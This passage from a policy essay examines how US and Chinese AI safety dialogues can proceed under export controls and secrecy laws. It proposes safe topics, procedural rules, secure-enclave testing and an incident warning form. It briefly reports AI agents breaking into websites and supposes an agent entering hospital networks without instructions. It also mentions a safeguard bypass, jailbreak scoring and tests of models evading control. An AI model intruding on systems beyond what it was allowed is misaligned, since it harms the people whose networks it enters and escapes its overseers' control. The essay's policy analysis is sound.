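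The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had an interest in minimising the problem, and the government has never published its reasoning. Seth's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the curbs were meant to keep infrastructure safe. The Next Web reported that the role of an alleged China link remained unclear.

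The order's reach surprised lawyers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two departures from earlier practice. Commerce treated the model itself as controlled technology, whereas the abandoned 2025 rule had covered only weights. It also treated sending prompts to a model over the internet as a release of technology, although it had concluded in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software was not an export. One of the legal grounds concerned military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but the order applied equally to civilians from countries such as Canada.

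Commerce relaxed the order on 26 June by exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks and to work with the government on how it releases models. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement. MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in July that the government still restricted Mythos 5 to approved American users. Anthropic's account may explain the discrepancy. The legal control had gone, but the company was still agreeing with officials which partners, including foreign ones, could have the model.

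America's allies lost access too. The European Union negotiated for weeks to use Mythos and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Chatham House argues that cutting off foreign AI safety institutes weakens the shared evidence governments would need in a crisis. The British institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. If even a close ally can lose access without notice, an American engineer can't promise a Chinese partner that a joint test will still be possible next month.

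### What laboratories keep to themselves

Company rules usually restrict laboratory staff more than export law does. Employees agree not to share unpublished results, even after they leave. OpenAI also told departing staff that they could lose their vested shares unless they promised not to criticise the company, but it dropped the practice in May 2024 after press reports. The next month, current and former employees of several laboratories published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about risks.

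A California law in force since January 2026 protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people in the company, but not those who tell a foreign scientist. An American engineer alarmed by a test result is in much the same position as her Chinese counterpart, since each can lawfully alert her own government but not the other engineer.

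Companies publish summaries of their biological and cyber tests but usually withhold the questions and the prompts that worked. Anthropic described the Amazon bypass only in general terms. It has also proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to score jailbreaks on four scales:

- how far they take a user beyond existing tools
- how many different attacks they help with
- how much work it takes to turn them into an attack
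- how easily somebody else could find them.

Delegates could use these scales to tell each other how serious a jailbreak was without explaining how it worked.

Laboratories limit what their own staff know, too. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted access to information about new models after becoming worried about foreign spying. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade secret theft involving the company's AI computing systems. An engineer at a workshop may therefore know very little about a model another team is training.

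Companies that test their models with government agencies are also bound by official secrecy. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, because under the US Atomic Energy Act information about their design is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. Since 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American arsenal, has tested Anthropic's models in a classified setting. In August 2025, the agency and Anthropic announced a filter that recognises dangerous nuclear conversations. The agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs instead of its secret test questions. Anthropic wrote artificial conversations based on the list, and the filter sorted 96% of them correctly in early tests. Anthropic's staff can discuss that method with Chinese colleagues, but they could not disclose the agency's questions even if they knew them.

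Since June, Anthropic has also promised the US government earlier access to powerful models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks and an advance look at its reports on misuse. It has made no similar promise to foreign governments.

### Why copying makes technical talk suspect

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic attributed about 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google have made similar accusations, and La Nación cites a Reuters report that the State Department complained to Beijing.

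These figures come from a competitor, and no outsider has published a check of the logs. When *Nature* published DeepSeek's R1 paper in 2025, DeepSeek denied having trained R1 on the reasoning of OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that R1's underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by other AI systems. Some copying can therefore be unintentional, though this would not explain thousands of fake accounts.

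Copying interferes with safety work because, from the developer's side, an evaluation can look like distillation. In both, somebody sends a large number of carefully chosen prompts and keeps the answers. Multiplying the environments, attempts and maximum steps in PACEbench, Shanghai AI Laboratory's cyber test, shows that one full run could send a model as many as

$$(17 \times 5 \times 80) + (15 \times 5 \times 150) = 18{,}050 \text{ requests.}$$

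Eight such runs would nearly match the volume that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, so volume alone would not distinguish the two, though the content of the prompts often would.

The suspicion also makes ordinary questions awkward. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to Chinese-controlled companies elsewhere. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* describes the increasingly sophisticated ways start-ups and researchers get around these limits. A Chinese evaluator who has tested Claude may not want to explain how she got access. An American asked which prompts best reveal a model's reasoning may wonder whether the questioner wants to test models or train one, since detailed reasoning is especially useful for copying a model.

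Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA Group, argues that publicly presenting Chinese progress as the product of "illicit extraction" will make technical safety talks harder, according to Domino Theory. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under President Biden, takes the opposite view and wants safety talks paired with tighter controls, arguing that a bigger American lead would give Washington more room to set rules. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) lends Triolo some support, reporting that by the end of August Beijing was publicly rebuking Anthropic as it set terms for the coming official talks. But if the accusations are true, keeping quiet about them would not make American engineers more willing to talk.

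### The political price of talking

Americans can face consequences for a conversation even if they break no rule. The clearest example from a safety dialogue is the official alarm over the Singapore meeting. Carnegie only provided the room, but the White House heard about a Chinese attempt to get a strategic technology. Matt Sheehan, who organised the meeting, defended it by saying experts from both countries must keep lines of communication open.

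Since 2011, a clause in annual US spending laws known as the Wolf Amendment has barred NASA and the White House science office from using their funds for bilateral cooperation with China unless they certify in advance that it poses no security risk. The science office helps set American AI policy, so its staff face a requirement that Treasury officials do not. When the two countries renewed their science agreement in December 2024, the American side limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies.

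Congress also looks at universities. In September 2024, House Republican investigators counted almost 9,000 papers that had Chinese co-authors and American defence funding. Berkeley then moved to give up its stake in a joint institute with Tsinghua in Shenzhen. The SAFE Research Act, a 2025 House proposal, would have denied federal science grants to researchers with certain Chinese ties, including past co-authorship, but Congress left it out of that year's defence law. The proposal might still deter young researchers from writing papers with Chinese colleagues.

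In November 2026, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive for two weeks after admitting to relationships, including one with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. American authorities suspect her of spying for China, an allegation Beijing calls baseless. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that export control bills from both parties are now heading for the year-end defence legislation. The affair was unrelated to safety dialogues, but it gives company lawyers another reason to discourage private contact.

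Publishers and conference organisers have sometimes restricted participation more than the law required. In May 2019 the engineering society IEEE told its journals not to use Huawei staff as reviewers, but reversed the decision within days, after consulting the Commerce Department. In March 2026 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, published rules that seemed to exclude authors from institutions on several American lists. Chinese scientific bodies threatened a boycott, and the organisers narrowed the rule to people and organisations under full Treasury sanctions, a much shorter list. Both cases suggest that organisations should check what the law requires before excluding anyone.

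### How the two systems compare

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Controlled technology, classified information, company secrets, dealings with listed organisations | Similar subjects, plus work secrets and unpublished "intelligence" |
| Clarity | Public regulations and lists, but some orders arrive in private letters | Public statutes, but partly secret catalogues and no list of "intelligence" |
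| Who can ask for a ruling | Anyone, on export rules | Institutions; the secrecy law has no procedure for individuals |
| Most severe penalties | 20 years for export offences; life or death for the gravest espionage | Life or death for the gravest cases |
| Appeal | Licence appeals, petitions to leave the Entity List, lawsuits | The secrecy authorities settle doubts; courts hear cases in closed session |
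| Published science | Exempt from nearly all export controls | Public institutions must review it before release |

The appeal row makes the American system look slightly better than it is. Congress exempted most export control decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review, so a plaintiff generally has to show that the agency exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued in June, arguing that the agency had exceeded its powers. An organisation can petition to leave the Entity List, but the committee of government departments that runs it needs a unanimous vote to remove a name and only a majority to add one. Appeals can still succeed elsewhere. In October 2026 a federal judge ruled for Alibaba and blocked some of the restrictions that came with its place on a separate Pentagon list.

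There is a serious case that the Chinese and Western systems resemble each other. The main American espionage statute protects information "relating to the national defense" even if it is not classified. Britain's National Security Act of 2023 goes further and covers information that the state could reasonably be expected to restrict. Giving such information to a foreign power for a purpose harmful to British interests can bring a life sentence. In 1980 the US Supreme Court made Frank Snepp, a former intelligence officer, surrender the profits from a book he had not submitted for review, although the government did not claim that it contained secrets. The letter to Anthropic also had features that foreigners criticise in Chinese law. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* criticises such private directives for leaving industry and the public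 uninformed about the threat.

China and the United States both protect competitiveness as well as security. China's scientific secrecy rules do so openly, and American companies have adopted the same aim. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that safeguards on its models stop adversaries from using Claude to improve their own chips.

The case that Western and Chinese restrictions differ in kind rests mostly on the treatment of published science and on people's ability to challenge the state when it is wrong. In 1945, an American appeals court overturned the espionage conviction of Edmund Heine, who had compiled reports on the aircraft industry for Germany from publicly available sources. Chinese law offers less protection, because its rules on combined data and its definition of "intelligence" might both cover a similar report. Americans can also challenge the government in public.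 Anthropic published its disagreement on the day the order arrived. In 2021, a judge acquitted Anming Hu, a University of Tennessee engineer accused of hiding his links to a Chinese university, after an open trial showed how weak the case was. A Chinese company that published its objections to a secrecy order might commit an offence by describing the order.

The second case seems stronger for independent scientists. An American professor may publish without asking anyone, while her Chinese counterpart at a public university needs a review before releasing the same slides. The first case describes laboratory staff better, since engineers at Anthropic and Alibaba both need their employer's consent and cannot safely discuss an unreleased model. The choice of guests can therefore distort what each side concludes about the other. If an OpenAI engineer meets a Fudan professor who has just published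 a paper on how models deceive their testers, the American will probably decline to answer more often.

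## How can a dialogue protect its participants and still be useful?

The organisers of a dialogue choose its subjects, guests and venue, and decide what happens to the notes. Good choices can spare a Chinese participant most of the questions she would have to refuse to answer. They cannot make a disclosure lawful if Chinese secrecy law or American export rules forbid it, and some of the precautions that protect her also make the meeting less informative.

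### Topics that leak little

Shortly before the Geneva talks, Guest and Williams (2024) asked in *Topics for track IIs* what American and Chinese experts could discuss without harming either country's security. They worried about proliferation, which is the spread of knowledge about how to build AI with stronger offensive or dual-use abilities. They also worried about unintended capability disclosure, which happens when others learn, against a government's wishes, how strong its country's AI already is. An engineer who explains how her company made its model better at writing code contributes to proliferation. If she mentions only that an unreleased model can break into bank networks, she discloses a capability, although nobody could copy the model from her remark.

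A rival who learns of a weakness can exploit it, and one who is more certain of the other side's strength may act more boldly. The effect on an AI race is less clear. In one formal model, more information about rivals makes a race more dangerous, but in a later model this happens only where a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Guest and Williams therefore think national security is a firmer reason for caution than the fear of a race.

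The first two columns of the table summarise their lower-risk topics. The third adds the Chinese rule most likely to cause trouble, which they did not consider.

| Topic | Why it leaks little | Where a Chinese speaker could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' safety practices, such as outside audits and red-teaming | It concerns procedures more than model design | Her employer's unpublished practices are trade secrets |
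| Lessons from national regulation | Most of the rules are public | A regulator's internal views may be work secrets |
| International institutions and red lines | Nobody needs unpublished facts | Her government's negotiating position may be a state secret |
| Keeping dangerous AI from third countries | Both countries gain | Details of how a company guards its weights are trade secrets |
| How accidents or misuse could happen | Published research is enough | An unpublished finding may be intelligence |
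| Safety techniques that do little to make models more useful | They give a rival little help | Unpublished code may need an export licence |
| Tests of whether a model can evade human control | A rival could hardly use the ability as a weapon | Unpublished test findings may be intelligence |

The safety techniques they have in mind include detecting when a model behaves abnormally, discouraging it from acquiring power, and keeping several AI systems safe when they interact. Training models on human feedback is a worse choice because it makes them more useful as well as safer.

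Sharing tests for offensive abilities seems riskier than sharing tests for evasive ones. Testers usually check for a dangerous ability by trying to bring it out through careful prompting or further training, so explaining the best ways to bring out hacking or biological skills would help a rival acquire them. It is harder to imagine a country using a model's ability to escape human control against somebody else. Even so, a method for testing whether an agent can copy itself may help people build better agents.

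Participants can also reveal sensitive information while discussing a safe subject. If a participant says that her company has started red-teaming for biological weapons, listeners may conclude that its models have become good enough to need it. They may draw a similar conclusion if she keeps steering a discussion of AI disasters towards cyberattacks.

Guest and Williams screened topics for harm to security but not for legal risk to the speaker. They suggest, for example, that participants share their unpublished insights into evasive tests. An American professor could usually do so safely, but a Chinese professor might be providing intelligence. Guest and Williams leave out offensive testing, though a Chinese scientist can quote the hacking scores that Shanghai AI Laboratory has already published.

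Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for areas where the two countries agree. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, standards, company white papers and the papers that accompany new models. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English marked 430 passages about particular risks or ways of governing AI. Two of them then graded the overlap between the countries on each subject as strong, moderate or weak.

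They found strong overlap on the danger of unreliable systems, on users' need to know how a system works, on using AI to improve safety, and on bringing companies, academics and officials together. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, model evaluations, red-teaming and outside auditing. It was weak on privacy, liability, risk assessments and information disclosure. The weak overlap on disclosure is a problem because disclosure is what a safety dialogue most needs. They recommend that the two governments discuss tests for security-related abilities, that standards bodies work on the reliability of commercial products, and that scientists discuss using AI to test AI.

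The grades are judgements, and the team did not formally measure how often its coders agreed. Much of the American material came from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump has rescinded. Siddiqui and colleagues also warn that common ground may not be where dialogue is most valuable. They did not ask what a Chinese participant could lawfully say, but every document they used was public, so she can quote any of them.

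### Rules of procedure

A dialogue on the digital economy offers a useful model. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025) is the joint text of a four-day meeting in Beijing, which the committee convened with a Chinese partner, the China-U.S. Green Fund. Former officials and experts spoke off the record, then published their recommendations and the names of the delegates. The text sometimes attributes a view to one side, but never to an individual. For example, it records that Chinese participants described their country's controls on rare earths as a response to American chip controls.

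A delegate's university can therefore see that she attended and what the group concluded, but outsiders cannot tell which remarks were hers. This protection is weaker when few people could have made a remark. The Chinese delegation included the executive secretary of the national semiconductor industry association, so attributing a remark to "a Chinese chip industry participant" would have narrowed the source to very few people.

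The text has no rules on notes, recordings or refusing to answer. The organisers of an AI safety dialogue would need to settle these and several other matters.

An agenda that participants clear in advance protects them from surprise questions and gives them evidence of good faith if somebody later complains. Eight weeks' notice leaves some time for secrecy rulings and travel approvals. Participants will not have cleared any subject that the organisers add on the first morning.

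Written questions let a participant answer from a text that her institution has reviewed. But foreigners may overlook that a detailed list of questions from a foreign organisation to a Chinese expert looks rather like a request to collect information. The Counter-Espionage Law covers activity that a foreign party directs, so it would be safer to send the same questions to all American and Chinese participants through the Chinese co-host, and to publish the questions afterwards.

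The co-host, usually a university or research institute, protects Chinese guests from mistakes about local rules. Its staff know which office must approve what, and can remove a dangerous question before participants see it. In return, the co-host will expect a say in the agenda and guest list, and its staff have the same duty as other citizens to report suspected leaks.

The choice of venue decides which travel and data rules apply:

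- In China, Chinese guests avoid the exit approvals that now affect some senior company researchers, but foreigners bring their laptops and notes within reach of the Chinese authorities.
- In the United States, Chinese guests may not get visas. The Beijing group asked Washington to ease conference visas for Chinese scholars working on chips and AI.
- In a third country such as Singapore, neither side has to visit its rival, but the Chinese guests still need permission to leave.
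- A video call avoids travel, but anyone can secretly record it, and disclosing a secret on screen is no less illegal.

A ban on recordings prevents a speaker's exact words from spreading. It should cover automatic transcription tools, which may send the conversation to a company's servers. Notes are harder to settle. If twenty people take their own, twenty versions of a Chinese delegate's words leave the room, and American investigators may demand some of them. But if nobody keeps a record, she cannot disprove a compatriot's false report about what she said. The best compromise is probably one short summary that both co-hosts write and keep. It could list the subjects and published sources discussed, but not individual remarks.

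An agreed public statement protects participants from misquotation and from being misrepresented in other people's press releases. The co-hosts could circulate a draft before anyone travels so that Chinese universities can review it. After that, they could allow only changes that cut or clarify the text. This would frustrate drafters who have good ideas during the meeting, but they could save them for the next one.

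Finally, anyone should be able to decline a question without giving a reason. This protects a speaker from having to choose between breaking the law and explaining a restriction that may itself be sensitive. If only Chinese delegates decline, each refusal attracts attention, so the chair might first put difficult questions to the American company staff, who will often decline too. However, listeners learn very little from a refusal that anyone can make for any reason.

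### Why the Chatham House Rule gives no legal protection

Many dialogues use the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use the information they receive but not reveal who said it or who else took part. The Rule is a promise among participants, and the usual penalty for breaking it is not being invited back.

Chinese law punishes the act of unlawfully giving protected information to a foreigner, so a speaker commits the offence when she discloses it, even if her listeners keep it confidential. Their promise of confidentiality does not bind Chinese investigators or release other Chinese participants from their duty to report a leak. Nor would it stop an American court from ordering a participant to testify.

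A Chinese speaker needs the information she shares to stay private, but the Chatham House Rule only conceals who shared it. If a company's chip count appears in a Washington report credited to "a workshop participant", Chinese investigators can look up which citizens travelled to the workshop and which of them, perhaps only one, knew the figure. A stricter rule, under which nobody may use what they hear, would at least keep the figure out of the report, though it has no more legal force.

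The Chatham House Rule is still useful for opinions. A Chinese scholar discloses no secret by saying that her government should regulate open-weight models more strictly, but being quoted by name in a newspaper could damage her career.

### Ways of sharing less

Participants can often get what they need without anyone disclosing sensitive facts. The usual substitute for sharing results is sharing test methods. The Beijing group thought that methods whose results each side could interpret were a more realistic near-term goal than uniform standards.

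Two institutions can check whether their testing methods agree by testing the same open-weight model. Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai and an institute in London each test a model's ability to copy itself. The laboratory reports a success rate of 20% and the institute 60%. They then swap tests. If the institute also gets 20% with the laboratory's test, that test is harder. If it gets 50%, its testers are better at getting the model to show this ability, and the laboratory has probably been underestimating its other models too. The laboratory still has to clear its test software and results for release, but the results concern a model that anybody can examine.

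Delegates can practise on invented incidents without describing real ones. The danger is that somebody asks a retired official what his ministry would do next, and he answers from experience. Organisers can reduce this risk by having the Chinese participants play the American government and the Americans play the Chinese one. Each side then has to reason from public knowledge, and can see how the other imagines its government.

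In parallel national action, each country takes the same step at home and announces it, without exchanging data. The best precedent is from 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced on 27 September that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet steps on 5 October. They did not sign a treaty or agree to inspections. On AI, both governments could require developers to report dangerous test results to their own authorities, or to run the same list of tests before releasing a model.

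Parallel action doesn't require any Chinese scientist to give a foreigner anything, but nobody can check whether the other side has followed through. American officials later doubted that Russia had carried out everything it had promised. Parallel action is more convincing when outsiders can see the step, such as a developer withholding a model's weights.

### A test that reveals one answer

Some technical methods can confirm a single fact about a model while hiding everything else. One of the most developed uses a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. A foreign institute could use one to learn whether an unreleased Chinese model scores below an agreed danger threshold on a test, without either side showing the other its material.

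1. The developer computes a fingerprint of the model's weights, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the file. The fingerprint does not reveal the weights.
2. The two sides agree on the test program and the danger mark. Each can read the program, which contains no questions and no weights.
3. The developer sends encrypted weights to the enclave, and the institute sends encrypted questions.
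4. The chip produces a signed statement of exactly which program it is running. Both sides check the signature, and only then release the keys that unlock their files.
5. The program runs the test inside the enclave, gives both sides the fingerprint and the word "below" or "above", and deletes the rest.

The fingerprint is especially useful with developers who eventually publish their weights. Once the weights are public, anyone can compute their fingerprint and check whether they belong to the model that was tested.

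The answer reveals very little only if the institute cannot keep asking. If scores run from 0 to 100 and it may repeat the test with a new mark each time, it can halve the remaining range with every answer. Since

$$2^7 = 128 > 101,$$

seven answers are enough to find the exact score. The two sides should therefore fix the mark and the number of runs beforehand.

Engineers have shown that the method works on a small scale. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, ran a trial with Anthropic and the British AI Security Institute. The trial used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and public biology questions in place of secret ones. Researchers at Cambridge built a similar prototype in 2025 and tested one of Meta's Llama models. Neither trial involved an unreleased frontier model or two governments that distrust each other.

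Using enclaves between China and the West raises three problems. First, the signature is only as trustworthy as the chip's maker, and the leading makers are American, so a Chinese developer might suspect a back door. Second, the machine's owner might cheat. In October 2025, American researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the secret keys behind such signatures from a server they could physically open. The institute would have to worry about this if the server were in Hangzhou. Putting it in London would shift the worry to the developer, which would also be sending unpublished weights abroad. Third, a fixed list of questions is a weak test of an agent, which skilled testers examine by trying one approach after another for days.

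Before the test began, a Chinese institution would also need clearance to report either answer, "below" or "above". If it had clearance for only the reassuring answer, others could infer the other one from its silence.

In a similar arms control effort from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on equipment to confirm that a sealed container held weapons plutonium while showing inspectors only a green or red light. The engineers made good progress, but the governments never put the system into use. Secure enclaves seem suitable now for a joint experiment on an open-weight model, but not yet for checking a treaty.

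### What could an incident warning say?

The US and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI incident channel, but have not published its terms. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks who would be on each end of the channel and whether the agreement defines an incident. The term might cover a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not explain what would happen after an alert.

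The channel would matter most when an AI system did something that looked like an attack. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents broke into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher cited by The Straits Times, says it is unclear how Beijing or Washington would convince the other that a similar intrusion was not deliberate.

In the earlier example, where a Chinese company's agent breaks into American hospital networks, most of the information Washington needs in the first hours is in the hospitals' own logs, but the hospitals would need time to find it.

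| Part of the warning | Example | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, and when | "An AI agent has entered hospital networks in the United States since 02:00 Beijing time, without instructions" | The task the agent was doing |
| How to recognise it | Internet addresses, account names and file names that it used | Software flaws that nobody has disclosed |
| What the company has done | "Stopped at 05:10. Copies may remain on rented servers" | The company's security arrangements |
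| Which model | The name, if the public can already use it; otherwise "an internal model" | Size, scores and training methods |
| What comes next | A contact who is always available, and the time of the next message | Names of the engineers |

China's rules on software vulnerabilities make an exception for the product's supplier, so the company could tell the software's maker about the flaw directly. The government did not mention the flaw in its warning.

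No form can prevent all disclosure of capabilities. If Beijing reported that an agent had broken into a hospital, it would reveal that a Chinese company has an agent able to do so. But the Americans would probably learn this anyway when they investigated the intrusion, so the warning would reveal less than it seems to.

Saying that the intrusion was an accident would not persuade anyone, since an attacker would say the same. The addresses and account names are better evidence because they let the hospitals find the agent and shut it out, so an attacker who still wanted access would be reluctant to share them. An attacker could still send a partial list, so the message would make an accident a more likely explanation without proving it.

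It is harder to establish who could send the message in time. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* ("What an AI safety channel should include") that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. The voluntary accord that companies signed at the White House in September does not require it either. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is working on reporting arrangements but cannot enforce them. A Treasury official might therefore have nothing to send because the company had not told him about an incident. The main federal testing centre, with a budget of about $15 million a year, is also poorly equipped to check a company's account overnight.

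Chinese agencies have more power over companies, but Lee and Hedlin note that no single body is responsible for AI safety. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious network incidents within an hour, and most other operators within four hours. The rules seem to be aimed at damage to Chinese networks, so they might not cover an AI agent that broke into a foreign one.

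The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, is the most plausible sender of a Chinese warning. Asia Society thinks the regulator's threat assessments probably reach the top leadership quickly, because Cai Qi, President Xi's chief of staff, sits on the Party commission that oversees it. The Foreign Ministry lacks the rank to direct the agencies involved. But He Lifeng's trade negotiators lead the AI dialogue, and nobody has said how a warning would get from the regulator to them.

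Ordinary secrecy procedures would also be too slow, since a ruling can take four weeks and the hospitals need an answer the same day. The two governments could solve much of this by approving the blank form in advance instead of reviewing each message. Chinese authorities would allow the kinds of facts it lists to go to a named American office under a confidentiality agreement. A duty officer would then only have to decide whether the incident fitted the form. The Americans would need a similar standing permission from their companies and intelligence agencies.

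Washington and Moscow opened Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in 1988, with staff on duty around the clock. The centers exchange notices of missile launches and other events in formats the governments agreed on beforehand, so nobody has to negotiate wording during an emergency.

A good form is no use if one side stops answering. China suspended a military hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to revive it in November 2023 but have made limited use of it since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Officers from both sides discussed crisis communication again in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. An AI channel that depends on trade negotiators could go unanswered during a trade dispute, so it might be safer to have technical staff run it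 and send a test message every week.

### A two-day agenda

Suppose a Chinese university and an American think tank invite twenty scientists, company researchers and former officials to Singapore. They have eight possible subjects.

| Session | Subject | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | What "safety", "security" and "incident" mean | Discuss | Published definitions are enough, and the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security |
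| Day 1 | Tests of whether a model can escape human control | Discuss | The methods are published and hard to turn into weapons |
| Day 1 | Both sides' results on one open-weight model | Discuss | Each institution has cleared its own results beforehand |
| Day 1 | Tests for help with biological weapons | Discuss in general terms | Delegates can say which skills developers should test, but not how to bring them out |
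| Day 2 | A warning form, tried on an invented incident | Discuss | The form contains no real events |
| Day 2 | Ways to check a limit on computing power | Discuss in general terms | Methods on paper are safe, but chip types, suppliers and locations are not |
| Day 2 | Test results for unreleased models | Leave out | They may be intelligence in China and are confidential in both countries |
| Day 2 | How armed forces use AI | Leave out | A university secrecy office cannot judge what is safe, and no one present commands any forces |

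The organisers should remove the last two items before sending the agenda to anyone, because a Chinese secrecy office that saw "military AI" on the programme might refuse permission for the whole trip. This would also free most of the second afternoon, which the group could spend repeating the incident exercise with the roles swapped.

Chinese participants can talk about loss of control more comfortably than they could at Geneva, because they can start from Xi's call in Shenzhen for human control of AI and then discuss how to test for it.

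Both sides need to be careful in the biological session. Asia Society thinks that chemical, biological and nuclear risks may be the easiest early subject for official technical exchange, since neither government wants such knowledge to reach third parties. But the most detailed American work on nuclear risks is classified, so the American delegates might have to decline questions as often as their Chinese colleagues.

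Comparing results on the open-weight model would take the most preparation, perhaps three months for the tests and the reviews. If one institution did not get clearance in time, the chair could replace the session with a discussion of both sides' published methods.

### Are safe topics dull?

Critics could say that an agenda like this protects participants by avoiding everything important. It leaves out unreleased models and military systems, where a surprise would do the most harm. The people who know about these are busy and may not travel to Singapore to discuss published papers. Guest and Williams concede that discussions of several of their topics would be more productive if participants could cite unpublished findings. A friendly meeting could also give false comfort, since officials may cite it as proof that they have the risks under control.

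Discussions of published material can still be useful. For instance, an hour with the people who ran Shanghai AI Laboratory's hacking test could settle whether any model actually got past a firewall. Routine work can also be what governments need. A nuclear risk centre's message formats, for example, have to exist before an emergency. The Beijing group hoped that Track II talks on future mobile networks would give official negotiators a "technical menu", and a tested warning form would do the same for AI.

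No set of rules will let a professor tell foreigners what an unreleased model can do. A government that wants to know this should ask for an official channel for sharing information cleared for release. A safe agenda is worthwhile if it produces something people use, such as a form that officials adopt or a test that another laboratory repeats. Organisers could check for this a year later. If two meetings in a row have produced nothing of the kind, they should change the topics or spend the money elsewhere.
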